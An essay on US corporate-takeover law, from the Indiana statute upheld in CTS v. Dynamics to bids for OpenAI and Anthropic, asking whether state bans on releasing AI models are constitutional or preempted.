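By then 37 states had takeover laws, and legislatures wanted a version that would survive in court. Indiana passed one in 1986. If a buyer's new shares would take it past 20%, a third or half of the votes in an Indiana company, it can vote those shares only if a majority of the other stockholders agree. The company's officers and inside directors can't vote on this. The buyer can require a stockholder meeting on the question within 50 days.

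Six days after the governor signed the law, Dynamics Corporation of America, which owned 9.6% of the Indiana company CTS, offered to buy enough shares to raise its stake to 27.5%. Two lower courts struck the law down, relying on *MITE*. The Supreme Court reversed them by six votes to three in *CTS Corp. v. Dynamics Corporation of America* (1987).

The majority treated Indiana's law differently from Illinois's partly because Indiana let stockholders, rather than an official, judge the bidder. Indiana's law also gave neither side a head start in communicating with stockholders, and its 50-day limit prevented indefinite delay. A bidder could buy the shares as soon as federal law allowed, or make its offer conditional on the shares getting voting rights.

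Indiana also regulated only corporations it had created, and only those with a substantial number of stockholders in the state. A company has one state of incorporation, so it would never face two conflicting rules on the voting rights of the same shares. States had always set such rules, and some of those rules slowed takeovers. Many companies, for example, stagger their directors' terms under state law so that a new owner can't replace the whole board at once. The majority thought that if Congress had meant the Williams Act to displace all such laws, it would have said so.

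Justice Byron White, who had written the main opinion in *MITE*, dissented, arguing that few bidders would pay for shares that might not carry votes, so Indiana's law would stop some offers altogether. He was probably right about the effect, but Justice Antonin Scalia, who voted with the majority, remarked that a law can be "both economic folly and constitutional". The decision means that a state can make its own corporations much harder to buy as long as it does so by defining the rights of their stockholders.

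### Bids for control of OpenAI and Anthropic

The law of corporate control clearly applies when someone tries to buy an AI developer, but the developer's structure may leave a bidder little to buy. On February 10, 2025, a group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for control of the nonprofit that governs OpenAI. A nonprofit has no stockholders, so Musk couldn't bypass the directors with a tender offer, and the Williams Act didn't apply. The directors unanimously rejected the offer four days later. They had no duty under *Revlon* to take the highest price, because they owed their loyalty to a charitable mission.

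The bid could still affect OpenAI's planned reorganisation. Directors of a charity who give up its assets must get fair value for them, and Musk had put a public price on what the nonprofit held. His lawyers told a court that he would withdraw the offer if the board dropped its plans to convert the company. OpenAI later countersued, calling the bid a sham meant to disrupt its business. In *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis puts the nonprofit's stake after the reorganisation at about 26%, worth roughly $130 billion. That is more than Musk offered, and the nonprofit also kept control.

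OpenAI's public benefit corporation (PBC) has stockholders, but a bidder who bought all their shares still could not appoint any directors, because that right belongs to the nonprofit. To get control, the bidder would have to persuade the nonprofit's board to give it up, and California's attorney general would get at least 21 days' notice before the board agreed.

A tender offer for Anthropic's Class A shares, the class meant for public investors, would be an ordinary one under the Williams Act, but it would be nearly pointless as a way to gain control. As long as the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most directors and the founders' single share carries 50.1% of the other votes, someone who bought all the public shares would control neither the board nor those other votes. Even acquiring the trust's share would not give a buyer a secure board majority, because the seventh director can't take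 office or be removed without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News.

KSL reported that the staggered board in Anthropic's filing takes effect only after most of the co-founders have left and their special share no longer exists. The directors will then divide into three groups serving three-year terms. If the trust's share had also disappeared by then, a hostile buyer would need to win two annual elections to get a majority. Under the filing, if an outsider acquired the trust's share, directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose.

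The fight over Airgas, a supplier of industrial gases, shows how well staggered terms can protect a board from a takeover. Air Products bid for the company in 2010 and won three seats on its staggered board. Airgas also had a poison pill, a plan that makes a takeover prohibitively expensive by letting other stockholders buy new shares at a discount if a bidder's stake crosses a set threshold. The three new directors studied the company and sided with their colleagues against the $70-a-share bid. In 2011 the Delaware Court of Chancery let the board keep the pill, and Air Products gave up. Airgas agreed in 2015 to a sale to another company for $143 a share.

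Twitter's board, by contrast, agreed to sell the company to Musk in 2022. Gadinis told the Associated Press that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing such a high price, however little they trusted Musk with a public forum. That probably overstates the law, since the *Revlon* duty begins when a board decides to sell, and the Airgas directors lawfully refused a generous bid. But he is right that directors of an ordinary company have trouble defending a refusal on grounds other than money.

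Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have more freedom to resist a takeover. Suppose a bidder for the invented developer Alder AI, now a listed PBC without a controlling stockholder, announces that it will publish the weights of Alder's most dangerous model. Under *Unocal*, the directors can treat that plan as a threat to the company's stated purpose and adopt a poison pill to block the bid. No Delaware court has decided how *Revlon* applies to a PBC, but the statute requires directors to balance the public benefit against the price. Corporate-control doctrine can therefore indirectly determine whether a model is released to the public.

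The federal government can also stop some acquisitions. The antitrust agencies get advance notice of large mergers and can ask a court to block them. Under a section of the Defense Production Act, the president can forbid a foreign purchase that threatens national security. Neither power lets an official stop the same company, under its existing owners, from releasing a model.

### The argument for treating releases like takeovers

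No published argument seems to use *MITE* and *CTS* to decide who may stop an AI release, so the version here is a reconstruction from the cases. Gadinis comes closest, arguing that corporate law already works as AI law because the important decisions about training, testing and deployment happen inside companies. But he describes corporate law as giving directors discretion without telling them how to use it, and he doesn't use the takeover cases to limit what states may do.

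A developer that wanted to resist a state ban on a release could argue as follows:

1. A major release is like a change of control, because it moves power over something valuable from one group of people to another.
2. The decision to release is part of the corporation's internal affairs, which only its state of incorporation may regulate.
3. A state that forbids the release does what Illinois did to MITE's offer, because one state's decision stops a national transaction.
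4. Federal policy leaves informed companies and customers free to decide, as the Williams Act left the decision to informed stockholders, and a state veto upsets that balance.

If all four points held, boards would decide on releases under Delaware law, the federal government would limit itself to disclosure rules, and other states could not block releases.

### Control of a company and control of a model

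In a takeover, a new owner gains the power to elect the company's directors. When Alder releases a model, its customers gain the use of a product, but its stockholders keep the power to elect directors. The opening point is mistaken because these are different kinds of control.

This difference explains why takeover law is unusual. Delaware's courts examine a board's resistance closely because directors who fight a bid may be protecting their own positions. Directors who approve or delay a model usually have no comparable conflict, so the ordinary business judgment rule applies. Congress passed the Williams Act to help stockholders who had to decide quickly whether to sell without knowing who was buying, a problem that people deciding whether to subscribe to a chatbot don't face.

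Publishing a model's weights looks more like a transfer of control, since the developer cannot take them back. Delaware requires a stockholder vote before a company sells, leases or exchanges substantially all of its assets, and a start-up's one good model might be most of its assets. But a developer that publishes weights keeps its own copy and usually receives nothing in exchange, so that rule probably doesn't apply. Even if it did, it would give the decision to Alder's stockholders and would not protect the people the model might harm.

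Control of a model can also change hands without a takeover. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, including its chief executive, and paid the start-up about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Microsoft didn't buy Inflection's stock, so the start-up's directors never faced a tender offer. A law meant to cover shifts of power over AI would have to cover licences and hiring as well as share purchases.

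### Whether a safety law regulates internal affairs

The internal affairs doctrine makes one state responsible for relations among a corporation, its directors, its officers and its stockholders, so that the company doesn't face conflicting demands. Under this doctrine, Delaware law determines whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can veto a release, even though OpenAI works in San Francisco. The doctrine doesn't cover whether the released model helps someone attack a hospital in Ohio, because the hospital is not a party to any of those relations.

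A board's decision to release a model can raise questions under both corporate law and state AI regulation. Suppose an AI developer is incorporated in Delaware and its charter requires four of its five directors to approve a release, but it goes ahead with only three votes. A stockholder can sue under Delaware law. If the model also failed a test that California required, California could enforce its own law however the directors had voted. Similarly, a Delaware chemical company can't defend itself against a pollution fine by showing that its directors followed the bylaws.

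State safety laws like California's SB 53 apply to developers wherever they are incorporated. In *MITE*, the same breadth weakened Illinois's defense of its takeover law, but only because Illinois had justified the law as a regulation of internal affairs. A state can instead justify a safety law as protecting its residents from cyberattacks. SB 53 requires large developers to describe the internal governance that supports their safety frameworks, but it lets each company decide who sits on its board and what the directors may veto.

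A California law requiring every frontier developer to give a board committee a veto over releases would be harder to defend in court. In *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to apply a California statute that would have given one class of stockholders a separate vote on a Delaware company's merger. The court relied on the internal affairs doctrine, under which the law of the state of incorporation governs a company's internal affairs, and it would probably treat a compulsory safety committee the same way. A California judge might not, since courts disagree about how far the Constitution requires them to follow the doctrine. The state could avoid the dispute by forbidding the dangerous release and leaving the company to organise its own committees.

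### How far a ban on a release resembles the Illinois law

The comparison with *MITE* is more serious here because a state with the power to stop deployment could halt a product that the developer wants to offer nationally. The developer might lose its lead over a rival through delay alone. The closest American example is the ban in New York's original RAISE Act, which the state repealed in March 2026.

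| | Illinois takeover law | Indiana takeover law | New York's repealed ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could block the transaction | Secretary of state | Nobody, but stockholders could withhold voting rights | A judge, in a suit by the attorney general |
| Companies covered | Any with enough ties to Illinois | Indiana corporations with enough stockholders in the state | Large frontier developers, wherever incorporated |
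| People protected | Stockholders | Stockholders | The public |
| Limit on delay | None on a hearing | Vote within 50 days if the buyer asked | None |
| Federal statute on the subject | Williams Act | Williams Act | None |
| Outcome | Struck down in 1982 | Upheld in 1987 | Repealed in 2026 |

Illinois could not have stopped MITE's offer only in Illinois, because a buyer who needs a majority of the shares has to be able to buy them everywhere. An AI developer, by contrast, can offer a model in 49 states and block users in New York by their location, though imperfectly. Arnold & Porter's memo for an industry group, *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), concedes that a *Pike* claim is unlikely to succeed where a company can separate markets in this way.

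Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, replies that a state rule about training does reach the whole country. He argues in Notice & Comment that farmers can build separate pens for pigs raised for the California market, but no laboratory can afford to train one frontier model for the Bay Area and another for everyone else. This is a good argument against conflicting rules on training, but a weaker one against rules on release, because a developer can put different safeguards around a single model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

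Frazier also objects to lawmakers who present themselves as protecting the whole nation. In The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*, he quotes the RAISE Act's sponsor promising to keep people safe in the "city, state, country, and world." Illinois lost partly because it had no legitimate interest in protecting stockholders who lived elsewhere. But New York still has an interest in protecting its own residents, who would be among the victims of a pandemic or a bank hack even if the model's user was in Nevada.

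That interest is also much stronger than the one in *MITE*, where Illinois offered investors little that federal law didn't already give them. No federal statute requires a developer to test a general-purpose model for catastrophic risk, so a state ban would not duplicate an existing protection. A developer could still argue that a ban prevents nothing if a rival sells an equally dangerous model, and a judge applying *Pike* would want evidence on that point.

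The part of *MITE* about direct regulation of other states got only four votes, and the Supreme Court read it narrowly in its 2023 decision on California's pork rules. The Court also suggested that the limit on such laws might come from the "horizontal separation of powers" among states rather than the Commerce Clause. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Territoriality Principle Without a Clause* reasonably asks which provision of the Constitution contains that principle. Despite this uncertainty, a federal appeals court applied the limit in 2025 to stop Minnesota from controlling the prices at which drug makers sold to wholesalers outside the state, according to Arnold & Porter. xAI used both theories against Colorado's AI law, according to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act*, but the court never ruled on them.

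Florida's request for an order against OpenAI's development of new models is probably the closest parallel to *MITE* now before a court. If the judge applied the order to work outside Florida, the state would be controlling conduct that other states allow. OpenAI could cite both *MITE* and *BMW v. Gore* (1996), in which the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish a company in order to change its lawful conduct elsewhere. California's attorney general doesn't have the same problem, because OpenAI has its headquarters and does much of its work in California.

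Open models are harder to fit into these categories. If Alder publishes a model's weights from Texas, it can't keep New Yorkers from downloading them from someone else, so a New York ban would keep Alder from publishing at all. Arnold & Porter think a company has a stronger constitutional claim when it can't avoid a state's market. But for the same reason, New York couldn't protect itself by waiting until the weights crossed its border. *MITE* doesn't resolve this, since a share sale in Connecticut posed no physical danger to people in Illinois. A court would probably look at how directly the model endangered people in the state, and a ban based on one expert's forecast would be hard to defend.

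The frontier laws enacted so far are much further from *MITE*. William Jay, an appellate lawyer, sees a risk even in laws that make a developer file disclosures before it markets a model. In *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, published by the investment firm a16z, he worries that companies would need New York's or California's permission to sell across the country. That concern fits the Illinois takeover law, which let the secretary of state reject a takeover bid, but New York's office has no such power over a dangerous model. Jay's fellow panellist Allon Kedem adds that courts may read a general state law as covering only what a company does in the state, which would remove most of the objection.

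### No federal AI statute to upset

The last point in the argument depends on a federal statute like the Williams Act, and there isn't one for AI releases. Even in *MITE*, where the statute existed and its sponsors had spoken at length about neutrality, only three justices found that it preempted the state law.

The June 2026 executive order on voluntary testing can't preempt state law, because preemption requires Congress to act or to authorise an agency to act, as Harvard Law Review explains. For example, in *CTS Corporation v. Dynamics Corporation of America* (1986), a Supreme Court brief filed jointly with the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission argued that Indiana's takeover law violated the Commerce Clause. The bidder lost even though it had the support of the agency that enforced the Williams Act.

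Alder's argument could be stronger if Congress passed a law on releasing AI models. A federal statute might, for example, give the Commerce Department 30 days to test a new model and then leave the developer free to release it, after Congress had considered and rejected a longer wait. If a state then let its attorney general hold hearings with no deadline, Alder could argue that the state had upset a balance Congress had deliberately struck. That argument would be much weaker against a state rule that fit within the 30 days. The Indiana law survived partly because its 50 days fell within a 60-day period already in the Williams Act.

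A clear preemption clause would make much of this analysis unnecessary, which is one reason for Congress to write one. The Williams Act had none, and the statute it belonged to had a savings clause that preserved state securities regulators' authority where it didn't conflict with federal law. In *CTS*, Justice Scalia thought this clause prevented courts from striking down state laws merely because their purposes conflicted with federal ones. The Supreme Court didn't adopt that view, and in its 2000 airbag case it found a conflict despite a savings clause. A savings clause in an AI bill would therefore help states defend their laws, but courts could still find those laws preempted.

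The takeover cases also don't show that the federal government should confine itself to disclosure. *Santa Fe* and *Business Roundtable* interpreted statutes that Congress had written about disclosure and voting procedures, and they don't limit what Congress may enact next. Congress could still give an agency power over the substance of a release, as the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would.

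### A release rule on Indiana's model

*CTS* may be more useful for drafting laws than for challenging them. Delaware could require any frontier developer incorporated there to get an independent committee's consent before releasing a model above a certain level of danger. Like Indiana's law, this would regulate only the state's own corporations, and each company would be subject to only one such rule. A deadline could prevent the committee from delaying a release forever by failing to decide. The statute would also remove the doubts that arrangements like OpenAI's now face about whether a contract can bind the board.

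Such a law would probably survive a constitutional challenge, although a developer would argue, as White did about Indiana's law, that a rule about votes was really a rule about what it could sell. The law's practical weakness is that companies can choose where to incorporate. Other developers could follow SpaceX out of Delaware if a majority of their stockholders' votes approved, and at a company with a controlling founder, the founder whom the committee was supposed to restrain could cast most of those votes.
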